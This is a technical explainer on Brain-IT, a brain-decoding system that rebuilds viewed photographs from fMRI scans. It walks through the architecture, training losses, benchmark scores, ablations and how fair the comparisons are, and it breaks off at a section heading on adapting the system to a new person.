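The embedding represents the voxel's role and is the same for every scan. A strong response makes the vector *x*ᵢ longer. A negative response, meaning the signal fell below its usual level, reverses the vector's direction. Each voxel then has 512 numbers that combine what it responds to with how much it responded in that scan.

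BIT next reduces the 40,000 vectors to 128 Brain Tokens, one for each functional cluster. A standard transformer would compare every voxel with every other, which comes to 1.6 billion pairs. Brain-IT instead uses an attention layer that *Masked Label Prediction* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced for graphs, which are sets of items in which only some pairs are linked. Brain-IT links each voxel only to its own cluster, so a voxel in an edge cluster contributes nothing to the token of a face cluster.

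The cluster's embedding *g* supplies the query, and the voxels supply the keys and values:

*q* = *Qg*, *k*ᵢ = *Kx*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ = *Vx*ᵢ

The attention formula given earlier turns the scores *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d* into weights *w*ᵢ, and the Brain Token is the weighted average of the values:

Brain Token = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The sum runs over the voxels of one cluster in one person's brain, about 300 on average. *Q*, *K* and *V* are learned matrices that all clusters and all participants share. (The layer also adds some learned constants, which don't change the principle.)

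To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a cluster has three voxels, embeddings have two numbers instead of 512, the matrices leave every vector unchanged, and the query is (2, 1).

| Voxel | Activity | Embedding | Activity × embedding | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.50, 0.30) | 2.33 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.78 | 17% |
| 3 | −1.0 | (0.9, −0.1) | (−0.90, 0.10) | −1.20 | 2% |

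The score of voxel 1 is (2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.3) / √2 = 2.33. The Brain Token is the weighted average of the three products, (1.26, 0.30). If voxel 1 had not responded, its weight would drop to 29%, voxel 2's would rise to 63%, and the token would be (0.17, 0.20).

A voxel's activity therefore affects both how much weight the voxel gets and what it contributes. In the example, the voxel with the strongest response dominates. If a voxel's embedding points away from the query, the voxel gains weight when its activity drops. In MindEye2's first layer, by contrast, each of the 4,096 outputs gives a voxel the same weight in every scan.

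Averaging 300 voxels into a token loses less information than averaging their activity values alone would, because voxels with different embeddings push the token in different directions. The average therefore still reflects which voxels were active. The 128 tokens together hold 65,536 numbers, 16 times as many as MindEye2's shared vector. Beliy and colleagues nevertheless describe the cluster embedding as a bottleneck that selects information. It determines which voxels count for most, and it has to work for every participant.

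During training, BIT receives only a random sample of the voxels in each scan. The software draws 15,000 voxels for each example, but it can draw the same one more than once, so only about 12,500 are different. This saves memory and stops the network from relying too heavily on any one voxel, which might be noisy or have no close counterpart in another brain. The attention layer can handle a changing set of voxels because the weights in a cluster always add up to one.

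### Fetching image features from the tokens

The second half of BIT, the cross-transformer, first uses self-attention to share information among the 128 Brain Tokens, which requires comparing only 16,384 pairs. In the giraffe scan, one cluster may carry evidence of an animal and another evidence of a long upright contour on the left, and self-attention can combine the two. Cross-attention then collects the information needed for each part of the picture.

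BIT collects information from the Brain Tokens using a separate set of vectors called query tokens, one for each feature it predicts. Training adjusts these from random starting values, and afterwards they are the same for every scan. Only the Brain Tokens, which supply the keys and values, depend on what the person saw.

The query tokens first collect information from the Brain Tokens as they come out of the clusters. Each of the next five blocks updates the Brain Tokens by self-attention and then the query tokens by cross-attention. Each of these layers has eight heads, which are parallel attention calculations with different learned matrices, so one query token can draw on several combinations of clusters at once. A final layer converts each query token to the length of the feature it predicts.

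Beliy and colleagues adapted this design from *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (Fu, Lian and colleagues, 2024). A masked autoencoder is a network that learns about images by filling in missing patches, typically with three-quarters of the picture hidden. In the original version, the hidden patches exchanged information while the network was reconstructing them. Fu and colleagues found that hidden patches attended much more to the visible patches (1.42 on average) than to each other (0.39). They then removed the exchange between hidden patches. The reconstructions stayed coherent, and the network did as well or better on later tasks such as recognising objects.

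Brain-IT's query tokens also don't exchange information directly, so neighbouring patches can be consistent only because they draw on the same Brain Tokens. It is less clear whether this is as harmless for brain scans as it is for photographs. A scan contains much less precise information than a quarter of a photograph, so an exchange between neighbouring features might help more. The image generator can later smooth out some of the inconsistencies.

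Because of this independence, training can use a random sample of the query tokens and ignore the rest. Fu and colleagues show that the expected error stays the same, though its estimate becomes noisier. Brain-IT uses this sampling for its thousands of structural features.

This design also avoids the problem the group sees in global vectors, because BIT never compresses the whole scan into one vector. BIT has no built-in map of the visual cortex either, so it has to learn from examples that a given cluster covers, say, the upper left of the picture. But it only has to learn this for 128 clusters, and it can use everyone's data to do so.

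### The semantic features

For the semantic branch, BIT predicts 256 CLIP embeddings, one for each patch in a 16 by 16 grid. Each embedding has 1,664 numbers, for a total of about 426,000 per picture. MindEye2 predicts the same kind of embeddings, which its image generator takes as input.

Training has two stages. In the first, the software compares each predicted embedding *ĉ*ₚ with the real embedding *c*ₚ that CLIP computes from the photograph, and minimises the squared difference, or L2 loss:

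loss = Σₚ ‖*ĉ*ₚ − *c*ₚ‖²

This gives BIT a target for every patch, but squared error favors averages when a scan is ambiguous. If a scan fits a brown horse and a brown cow equally well, the prediction with the smallest expected error lies halfway between their two embeddings, and there may be no real picture with that embedding. An image generator trained only on embeddings of real pictures can then produce a distorted image.

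The generator works well when given accurate embeddings. Scotti and colleagues retrained it without text, because adding text made the results less faithful. When they gave it the real embeddings of a photograph, it returned a picture almost identical to the original, and distortions were rare. Distortions were common with embeddings predicted from brain activity, even after MindEye2's diffusion prior had adjusted those embeddings.

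The same test shows that the name "semantic features" is imprecise. If a generator can rebuild a photograph almost exactly from these embeddings, they must also contain a good deal of information about layout and colour. Brain-IT's semantic branch can therefore recover some of a picture's structure on its own.

In the second stage, Beliy and colleagues connect BIT to the generator and train the two together. The usual way to train a diffusion model is to compress a photograph into a latent *z*, add random noise *ε*, and have the network estimate the noise:

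loss = ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*)‖²

*z*ₜ is the noisy latent, *t* is the amount of noise, and *c* is the guidance, here the 256 vectors that BIT computes from a scan. If *c* contains useful information about the photograph, the network can separate picture from noise more accurately. The software traces the remaining error back through the generator into BIT and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

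After this stage, BIT's output no longer has to match the real CLIP embedding, as long as it leads to the right picture, and the generator can adapt to the guidance that brain data can provide. The first stage is still a useful starting point, because a network that began with random guidance would have to learn the whole relationship between scans and pictures through the generator. The second stage therefore makes only small corrections. It runs for 10 passes through the data instead of 60, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts 50 times smaller. One drawback is that other software built for CLIP embeddings, such as a caption writer, may work less well on the adjusted vectors.

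### The structural features

The structural branch predicts how VGG would respond to the photograph. Beliy and colleagues first shrink the photographs to 112 by 112 pixels to limit the number of features. They use the last layer from each of VGG's five groups of layers. Each of these layers outputs a grid of feature vectors that describe different places in the picture.

| VGG layer used | Grid | Feature vectors | Sampled for each training example |
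| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (finest detail) | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 512 |
| Second | 55 × 55 | 3,025 | 512 |
| Third | 28 × 28 | 784 | 128 |
| Fourth | 14 × 14 | 196 | 64 |
| Fifth (largest shapes) | 7 × 7 | 49 | 16 |

The group shrinks the first two grids by merging each two-by-two square of neighbouring positions into one vector. In the second layer the squares overlap, which is why that grid is 55 positions wide. BIT needs 7,190 query tokens for the five grids. It uses 1,232 of them (17%) in each training example and all of them when decoding a new scan.

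For these features the group replaced squared error with InfoNCE, a loss from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats prediction as a multiple-choice test. The network produces a vector *p*, and the software compares it with several candidates, one of which is the true feature *t*. The usual modern form, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives it, is:

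loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*p*, *t*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*p*, *t*ⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum includes the true feature and all the wrong ones. The similarity *s* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The fraction in brackets is the probability of the true feature, given the network's prediction.

Suppose there are three candidates, τ is 0.2, and the prediction has a similarity of 0.8 with the true feature and 0.5 and 0.1 with the two wrong ones. The true feature gets a probability of 80%, and the loss is 0.23. If the 0.8 and 0.5 were swapped, the true feature would get only 18%, and the loss would be 1.73. Training can reduce the loss by moving the prediction towards the true feature or away from the wrong ones.

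Van den Oord and colleagues also proved that, with *N* candidates, the information shared by the prediction's source and the target is at least log *N* minus the loss. In Brain-IT, the source is the scan and the target is the VGG feature, so lowering the loss raises the minimum information they are guaranteed to share. That minimum can't exceed log *N*, so a test with few candidates can guarantee only a small amount of shared information.

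One benefit of InfoNCE is that it discourages vague predictions. Under squared error, a network that can extract little from a noisy scan does best by predicting the average feature for each place, which tends to produce a grey blur. Under InfoNCE, the average scores poorly because it resembles many candidates about equally. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) notes a more severe problem with squared error, in which a network can minimize its error by representing every patch with the same vector. This can happen only if the network also produces its own targets, so it doesn't affect Brain-IT, whose targets are fixed VGG features.

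Beliy and colleagues apply the InfoNCE loss to each VGG layer separately, so a prediction about fine edges is compared only with features from the same layer. The loss is low when a prediction is closer to the right feature than to the others, even if it doesn't match exactly. MindEye's developers found that an image generator that needs exact values can't use such predictions directly, but Brain-IT's structural branch passes its features to a procedure that tolerates more error.

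### Turning features into a sketch

That procedure searches for a picture whose VGG features fit the predicted ones as closely as possible. The five layers yield about 1.5 million feature values for a picture with only 37,632 colour values (three per pixel). No picture will match all the predictions, but errors in different features can partly cancel out.

Adjusting the pixels directly until the features fit is risky because many meaningless patterns can produce nearly the right features. The Kyoto group's 2019 method could avoid this by using a generator that had already learned what images look like. Brain-IT uses a deep image prior, a technique from *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) in which the generator isn't trained beforehand.

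The technique starts with an image network *f* whose weights θ are random. It receives a fixed block of random numbers *z* and outputs a picture. The software then adjusts the weights, and only the weights, until the picture fits. With Ψₗ for the features of VGG layer *l*, *u*ₗ for BIT's predictions and *D* for a measure of the mismatch, Brain-IT looks for:

θ\* = argmin over θ of Σₗ *D*(Ψₗ(*f*(*z*; θ)), *u*ₗ)

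The sketch is *f*(*z*; θ\*). All five layers count equally. The Kyoto formula has nearly the same form, but the software there keeps the trained generator fixed and searches for the best input.

It is surprising that this helps, because a network with millions of weights can produce almost any picture, including pure noise. Ulyanov and colleagues found that the network reproduces natural structure before noise. The error fell much faster when they fitted a network to a natural photograph, with or without added noise, than when they fitted one to the same photograph with its pixels shuffled or to plain noise. The network applies the same small filters to every part of a picture, which favours smooth areas and repeated textures over unrelated dots. If the fitting stops early enough, the picture contains most of the real structure and little of the noise. When the researchers fitted a network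 to a cartoon image with blocky compression damage, its output had no blocks after 2,400 rounds of adjustment, but had reproduced them by 50,000 rounds.

They also used the technique, as Brain-IT does, to recover pictures from the features of an image-recognition network. The pictures were much clearer than those made with a simple penalty on rough textures. For the deeper layers, they judged them more informative than the output of a generator trained for the job, which tended to produce something close to an average image.

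Brain-IT runs 2,000 rounds of fitting for each scan. In each round, the network produces a picture, VGG computes its features, and the software changes the network's weights to reduce the mismatch. The software also adds a little noise to *z* in each round, which Ulyanov and colleagues found helpful in some cases, and keeps a running average of the output, weighted mostly toward the last hundred or so rounds. The result is 112 by 112 pixels. This step is slow because the fitting starts from scratch for every picture. Ulyanov and colleagues reported several minutes of computing per image for their own restorations on 2017 hardware.

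In one example from Beliy and colleagues, the photograph shows a computer, and the sketch captures the colours of the screen and the desk. The deep image prior was not trained on pictures of animals or desks, so it can't add one that the predicted features don't support. BIT, however, was trained on tens of thousands of everyday photographs, so its predictions can reflect what such scenes usually look like as well as what is in the scan.

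### From the sketch to the finished picture

The diffusion model could start from pure noise and rely on the semantic features alone. Brain-IT gives it the sketch as a starting point, using a technique that Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, introduced for turning rough drawings into realistic images. The software enlarges the sketch to 256 by 256 pixels, compresses it into a latent *z*₀ and mixes in random noise *ε*:

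*z*ₜ = *a*ₜ*z*₀ + *b*ₜ*ε*

The numbers *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ set the proportions of sketch and noise. Noise wipes out fine details first because each covers only a few points, while a large area of one colour covers many and stays recognisable. This suits the sketch, whose broad layout is more reliable than its details. Meng and colleagues describe choosing the noise level as balancing realism and faithfulness. Too little noise leaves the sketch's smudges in the finished picture, and too much destroys the layout.

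Beliy and colleagues chose a moderate noise level. The diffusion model performs 38 steps of noise removal, starting from the level that its schedule assigns to step 14. At each step, cross-attention brings in the semantic features. Every location in the noisy picture supplies a query, and BIT's 256 vectors supply the keys and values. A location on a tall tan shape can thus draw on the vectors that indicate a giraffe, and the next round of noise removal makes the shape look a little more like a giraffe.

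Scotti and colleagues had tried something similar for MindEye2, but using the blurry image to condition the diffusion model made their results worse, probably because the CLIP embeddings already contained enough information about layout. They blended the blurry image into the finished picture instead. In Brain-IT, however, the combination beats the semantic branch alone on most measures, possibly because its sketches are better. MindEye2's blurry images matched the photographs well in brightness and colour but had little recognisable content, whereas Brain-IT's sketches often show what the objects are.

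The roles of the two branches overlap. Beliy and colleagues report that the sketch often corrects the content of the picture, and that the semantic branch often contributes important visual information. For example, a giraffe-shaped outline makes it harder for the diffusion model to produce a horse. But a wrong sketch can also spoil good semantic guidance, and vice versa. In the failures they show, one branch's output roughly matches the photograph but the other's does not, and the finished picture is wrong.

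Brain-IT then passes the picture through the standard version of Stable Diffusion XL, as MindEye2 does. This makes textures smoother and the whole picture more realistic, and it repairs small faults in faces, such as a cat's eyes in the paper's example. Beliy and colleagues call the improvement slight.

The refinement makes a picture look better but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what the person saw. When Scotti and colleagues tested this for MindEye2, online volunteers preferred the refined pictures 72% of the time. But brain activity that an encoder predicted from the unrefined pictures matched the real activity in the visual cortex slightly better (a correlation of 0.384, against 0.373 for the refined ones). A corrected cat's eye in a Brain-IT picture probably comes from Stable Diffusion XL's training images rather than the scan.

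The group's published code saves the sketch, the picture before refinement and the refined picture as separate files, so you can check at which stage a detail appeared.

### What the training costs

Training Brain-IT takes little computing time by the standards of current AI. Beliy and colleagues report training times on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which are common in data centres.

| Training stage | Hours | Processors | Processor-hours |
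| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural branch | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Semantic branch, first stage | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Semantic branch, second stage | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | | | 60 |

Joint training with the image generator uses two-thirds of the computing. This stage needs several processors, mainly because the generator uses so much memory. It processes only 16 examples at a time, compared with 128 in the first stage.

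The 60-hour total leaves out the Universal Brain Encoder, which takes about another day on one processor, and any trial runs needed to find good settings. The group held back a tenth of the training data to choose those settings. Above all, the total leaves out the training of CLIP, VGG and Stable Diffusion XL, and the 110,000 training steps on eight processors that MindEye2 used to adapt the generator. A university group can afford Brain-IT because others had already paid for those models and for the hundreds of hours of scanning behind the Natural Scenes Dataset.

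## How much more accurate is Brain-IT than earlier systems?

With a full set of scans from each participant, Brain-IT beats earlier systems on seven of the eight scores researchers usually report. Many of the gaps look small, partly because half of the scores are easy to do well on. Brain-IT's lead is larger on harder tests, but those tests also show that its pictures are further from perfect than the usual scores suggest.

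### The eight scores

Two of the scores compare the pictures directly. Pixel correlation measures how closely the colour values in the reconstruction rise and fall with those in the photograph:

*r* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x*ᵢ is a value in the photograph, *y*ᵢ is the value at the same place in the reconstruction, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. A perfect copy scores 1, as does one that is evenly darker or paler. Unrelated pictures score around 0.

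This score heavily penalises sharp details that are slightly out of place. For example, suppose the original is a row of six pixels, all black except for a white one in third place, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A reconstruction with the white pixel one place too far to the right has a correlation of −0.20 with the original. A grey smear across the middle four pixels, (0, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0), has a correlation of 0.32, although most people would say it looks less like the original.

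Structural similarity compares small patches of the two pictures in greyscale. For a patch *x* of the photograph and the matching patch *y* of the reconstruction, it is:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + *c*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *c*₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + *c*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *c*₂)]

μ is the average brightness of a patch and σ² is its variance. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when light and dark areas coincide, and the small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all patches, and identical pictures score 1. Colour makes no difference beyond its effect on brightness.

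The other six scores compare features that image networks extract from the two pictures. Four of them use two-way identification. For each reconstruction, the software takes the photograph that the participant saw and one other test photograph, and checks whose features correlate more strongly with the reconstruction's. The score is the percentage of correct choices over all such pairs, and guessing gives 50%. Two of these four scores use the second and fifth layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The other two use late features from the recognition network Inception and from CLIP.

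The last two scores are correlation distances, which equal one minus the correlation between the reconstruction's features and the photograph's, so lower is better. One takes its features from EfficientNet, another recognition network, and the other from SwAV, a network trained on unlabelled pictures. Researchers usually call the two direct comparisons and the AlexNet scores "low-level" and the other four "high-level".

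### Results with all the data

Beliy and colleagues compare Brain-IT with ten earlier systems. The table gives the averages over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 for Brain-IT and four of its closest competitors.

| Score | Brain-IT | MindEye2 | MindTuner | NeuroPictor | NeuroVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel correlation | 0.386 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.229 | 0.265 |
| Structural similarity | 0.486 | 0.431 | 0.421 | 0.375 | 0.357 |
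| AlexNet layer 2, two-way | 98.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| AlexNet layer 5, two-way | 99.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Inception, two-way | 97.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| CLIP, two-way | 96.4% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.321 |

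The clearest improvement is in pixel correlation, which is a fifth higher than MindEye2's, in line with the group's aim of getting positions and colours right. But Brain-IT's correlation of 0.386 is still low. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in pixel values that a straight-line fit would explain, roughly 15% for Brain-IT and 10% for MindEye2.

NeuroVLA has the best CLIP score and nearly ties with Brain-IT on SwAV distance. Its pixel correlation and AlexNet scores are much lower than Brain-IT's, so its pictures probably show the right kind of thing but with a less accurate layout. NeuroVLA might work as well for someone who only wants to know what a person saw.

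Brain-IT also leads on structural similarity, but this is a weaker measure of quality than the other scores. Takagi and Nishimoto's simple system scored 0.410 on it, well above the original MindEye's 0.360, but reached only 82.1% on CLIP identification, compared with MindEye's 93.3%. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, structural similarity hardly changed as researchers increased the number of training photographs from 225 to 9,000, while the other scores improved.

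### Harder tests

Brain-IT's two-way score of 96.4% means that in 3.6% of comparisons, a wrong photograph matches the reconstruction better than the right one does. With 1,000 test photographs, that is an average of about 36 of the 999 wrong ones for each reconstruction. The average for MindEye2 is about 70, so Brain-IT roughly halves the errors.

Two-way identification is easy because two random photographs usually have little in common. If someone saw a giraffe and the other photograph shows a pizza, a blurry picture of a large animal on grass is enough to identify the right one. The reconstruction needs accurate details only against a few of the 999 alternatives, such as photographs of other giraffes.

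Beliy and colleagues therefore added a 1,000-way test, in which the right photograph must match the reconstruction better than all the others. They also measured structural similarity in colour and a distance called LPIPS, which compares AlexNet features and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. They computed these scores themselves from pictures that the other groups published or sent them. All the results are for participant 1.

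| System | Right photograph out of 1,000 | Structural similarity in colour | LPIPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-IT | 39.3% | 0.472 | 0.596 |
| NeuroPictor | 25.5% | 0.375 | 0.628 |
| MindEye2 | 23.8% | 0.383 | 0.624 |
| MindTuner | 23.1% | 0.371 | 0.638 |

Guessing would give 0.1%. Brain-IT leads NeuroPictor by about 14 percentage points, far too much to be luck, since random variation with this many pictures is only about 1.5 points for each system. Still, measured by CLIP similarity, about six in ten reconstructions are closer to some other test photograph than to the right one.

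On average, 36 wrong photographs rank ahead of the right one, but in about 40% of cases none do, so the errors are very uneven. The other 60% of reconstructions would need an average of about 60 wrong photographs ahead of the right one to produce the same two-way score. Brain-IT therefore seems to get many pictures nearly right and some badly wrong, which the two-way average doesn't show.

The original MindEye scored 93% on a test with 982 photographs, but that score is not comparable because the software matched photographs to the scan's embedding rather than to a reconstructed image.

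Beliy and colleagues write that these extra tests reveal a big performance gap. The gap is big on the 1,000-way test and on structural similarity in colour, but Brain-IT's LPIPS distance is only 4% to 7% lower than the other systems'. If LPIPS tracks human judgement as well as the group believes, people may see less improvement in the pictures than the 1,000-way result suggests. The group reports no test in which people compared the pictures.

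Participant 1 is also the easiest of the four to decode. *Neurons++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer system that reconstructs both photographs and film, reports a pixel correlation of 0.424 for participant 1 and 0.311 for participant 7. Brain-IT's average on the 1,000-way test over all four participants would therefore probably be lower than 39.3%.

Another way to make the test harder is to check whether the reconstruction contains the right objects. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* ran an object detector on both the photographs and the reconstructions. The score counts only objects that the detector found in the photograph and that the dataset's human labels confirmed, so a perfect copy would score 100%. The paper's version of Brain-IT is slightly weaker than the published one because it was trained without the added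 photographs and their predicted scans.

| System | Same object | Any object of the same general kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 66.2% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 58.4% |

If the photograph showed a zebra, a reconstructed giraffe would count in the last column but not in the middle one. Brain-IT reproduced the exact object about half the time. It was only one point better than MindEye2 at getting the general kind right, so its advantage in content seems to lie mostly in distinguishing objects of the same kind.

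Even a high score on image features doesn't necessarily mean that a decoder has extracted more from the brain. In *CHASMBrain*, Vo, Bui and colleagues (2026) built an encoder to predict brain scans and passed the predicted scans to a decoder. The resulting pictures scored higher on CLIP similarity than pictures decoded from real scans. The researchers think their encoder filtered out noise that varies from one viewing to the next, but they also suspect that the measure interacts with the decoder's built-in assumptions about images, and they advise caution.

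### Which parts of Brain-IT matter

Beliy and colleagues removed or changed several parts of the system and measured the results using all the data. The table shows four of the eight scores, with MindEye2 for comparison.

| Version | Pixel correlation | Structural similarity | CLIP, two-way | EfficientNet distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system (128 clusters) | 0.386 | 0.486 | 96.4% | 0.564 |
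| Structural branch only | 0.438 | 0.505 | 85.8% | 0.688 |
| Semantic branch only | 0.336 | 0.431 | 95.2% | 0.602 |
| No added photographs | 0.365 | 0.494 | 95.2% | 0.592 |
| Anatomical clusters | 0.378 | 0.491 | 95.6% | 0.589 |
| 8 clusters | 0.379 | 0.492 | 95.6% | 0.588 |
| 32 clusters | 0.383 | 0.486 | 96.0% | 0.576 |
| 512 clusters | 0.392 | 0.491 | 96.1% | 0.569 |
| MindEye2 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 93.0% | 0.619 |

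The coarse sketch from the structural branch has a higher pixel correlation than the finished picture. The diffusion model replaces smudges with sharp details, and as in the six-pixel example, details in slightly the wrong place lower the score. The finished picture is much better on CLIP identification, so the group gives up some pixel accuracy for recognisable content.

The sketch does surprisingly well on some measures of content. Its Inception score is 95.9%, slightly above that of MindEye2's finished pictures, even though it was made without a diffusion model. The sketch may already show what many of the objects are, or the Inception score may depend on layout and colour more than the label "high-level" implies. The large drop in CLIP identification suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

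Without the sketch, the semantic branch matches or beats MindEye2 on seven of the eight scores and is 0.001 worse on the eighth, SwAV distance. Since Brain-IT's generator started out as MindEye2's, much of Brain-IT's advantage in content must come from how it computes the semantic features, or from training the generator together with BIT. Adding the sketch raises CLIP identification by another 1.2 points and accounts for most of the improvement in pixel correlation.

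The added photographs, paired with predicted scans, improve every score except structural similarity. Without them, Brain-IT still scores better than MindEye2 on all eight measures. But in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, training on predicted scans helped two other systems slightly more than it helped Brain-IT. For Brain-IT, the typical benefit was the same as having 1.9 times as many real training photographs. MindEye2 gained as much as it would have from 2.2 times as many, and Brain-Diffuser from 2.4 times. Some of Brain-IT's published lead therefore comes from extra training data that its competitors did not have.

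Functional clusters matter less to Brain-IT's accuracy than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. When the researchers instead aligned the participants' brains to a common template and grouped voxels by position, CLIP identification fell by only 0.8 points and pixel correlation by 0.008, while structural similarity rose slightly. This version also beat MindEye2 on all eight scores.

One reason may be that neighbouring voxels often respond similarly, so anatomical clusters are partly functional too. Brain-IT also learns a separate embedding for each voxel, whichever cluster it is in. Functional clusters might make more difference for a new subject with little data, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

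The number of clusters also has little effect. Results improve slowly from 8 to 128 clusters and then level off. At 256 clusters, four scores are slightly better than at 128, three are very slightly worse and one is the same. The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The eight-cluster version of Brain-IT helps test the paper's explanation of why earlier systems fall short. Its eight Brain Tokens of 512 numbers each hold 4,096 numbers in total, as many as the shared vector into which MindEye2 compresses a scan, yet it beats MindEye2 on every score. The size of that vector therefore can't explain MindEye2's lower scores. MindEye2 may do worse partly because it mixes all the voxels in one step, whereas this version of Brain-IT keeps eight groups apart, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell from this result.

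Beliy and colleagues don't report how well Brain-IT works if BIT and the generator aren't trained jointly, if squared error replaces InfoNCE for the structural features, or if the system is trained on only one person's scans. They show the effect of the final refinement in pictures but don't report scores for it. So it is fairly clear that the whole system works better than MindEye2, but much less clear why.

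### How fair is the comparison?

For the eight usual scores, Beliy and colleagues mostly used figures that other groups had published. This is common in the field, but it means the systems were not all tested under identical conditions.

Brain-IT used all 40 scanning sessions and all 1,000 shared photographs, but some other systems were tested on fewer photographs. The dataset's makers released the last three sessions only after a modelling competition in 2023, so some groups trained on 37 sessions and tested on 982 of the photographs. NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA are among the systems with results for 982 photographs.

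The 18 missing photographs can hardly affect the ranking. NeuroVLA scored 97.5% on CLIP identification with 982 photographs. Its average would fall to Brain-IT's 96.4% only if it scored about 36% on the other 18, well below chance. The three extra sessions gave Brain-IT 8% more data than groups with 37 sessions, which could help a little. Beliy and colleagues call the difference relatively minor.

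Whether each group averaged the responses to repeated viewings of a test photograph could matter more. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes averaging 2,770 test scans to get one for each of 982 photographs. Wang and colleagues also average theirs. Averaging can have a large effect, as it did in Kay and Naselaris's 2008 study.

The Brain-IT paper doesn't specify whether its test scans were averaged over repeated viewings of the same picture. If they were, the comparison with other systems that used averaged scans is fair, but the scores rely on a person seeing each picture up to three times. If they weren't, Brain-IT outperformed those systems with noisier input, and the published scores understate its advantage.

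Brain-IT also uses data from more of the brain, with more than twice as many voxels as MindEye2. MindEye2's voxels come from a region that the dataset's makers chose because it responded most strongly to the pictures, so the additional voxels are probably less informative on average, but they may still help. Beliy and colleagues don't report results for Brain-IT using only MindEye2's voxels, so it's unclear how much of its lead comes from the larger input.

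The best evidence that the lead is real comes from outside the Weizmann Institute. For *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, researchers at Seoul National University and Microsoft Research Asia trained Brain-IT themselves, again without the added photographs. They also fine-tuned MindEye2 from its published weights and scored both systems in the same way. The study was about how decoders handle unfamiliar subjects, so for each of 12 categories, such as animals or vehicles, the researchers scored pictures with and without that category separately. These are the averages for pictures without it, from systems trained on all the photographs:

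| Score | Brain-IT | MindEye2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel correlation | 0.365 | 0.281 |
| Structural similarity | 0.502 | 0.378 |
| AlexNet layer 2, two-way | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| AlexNet layer 5, two-way | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Inception, two-way | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| CLIP, two-way | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.581 | 0.619 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.345 |

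Brain-IT is ahead on all eight, and its scores are close to those that Beliy and colleagues report for the same version, with an identical pixel correlation. MindEye2's pixel correlation is well below its published 0.322, for unclear reasons, so the gap of 0.084 may exaggerate Brain-IT's advantage in layout. Brain-IT's lead in CLIP identification is two points, close to the 2.2 points that the published figures imply for this version. The comparison doesn't remove the difference in voxels, because each system kept its usual input.

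All of these comparisons, including the independent one, use test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, which can raise every system's scores.

### Newer systems

At least one later paper, by Wang and colleagues, mistakenly presents its system, Neurons++, as better than Brain-IT. It compares the full-data results of Neurons++ and other systems with the scores Brain-IT achieved using one hour of data from a new person. On pixel correlation, for example, it lists 0.355 for Neurons++ and 0.331 for Brain-IT. When both systems' full-data results are compared, Neurons++ does worse on all eight measures, including CLIP identification, where it reaches 93.8% and Brain-IT reaches 96.4%.

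*FPED* (2026) describes a system that scores slightly higher than Brain-IT on CLIP identification, at 96.7%. But its pixel correlation is only 0.240, and it also trails Brain-IT on the five other scores the paper reports. Like NeuroVLA, it captures the general content of a photograph well but is much worse at putting things in the right place.

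## What does one hour of scans from a new person achieve?

Few people will spend 40 hours in a scanner to train a computer to decode their brain activity, so Beliy and colleagues also tested Brain-IT on people who contributed only one hour of training scans. Brain-IT did about as well as MindEye2 does with 40 hours, and much better than MindEye2 or MindTuner does with one.

That hour adds to many hours of scans from other people. It adapts a trained system to one more brain and wouldn't be enough to build the system from scratch, as בליזובסקי (2026) pointed out in *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית*, on an Israeli science site. The "new" people were participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 of the Natural Scenes Dataset, each treated as a newcomer. If Brain-IT first trained on the other seven participants each time, as MindEye2 did, it had already learned from about 244 hours of scans. They also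 used the same scanner, did the same task and saw the same kind of photographs as everyone else in the dataset. The group hasn't reported results for anyone outside the dataset.

### Fitting the system to a new brain

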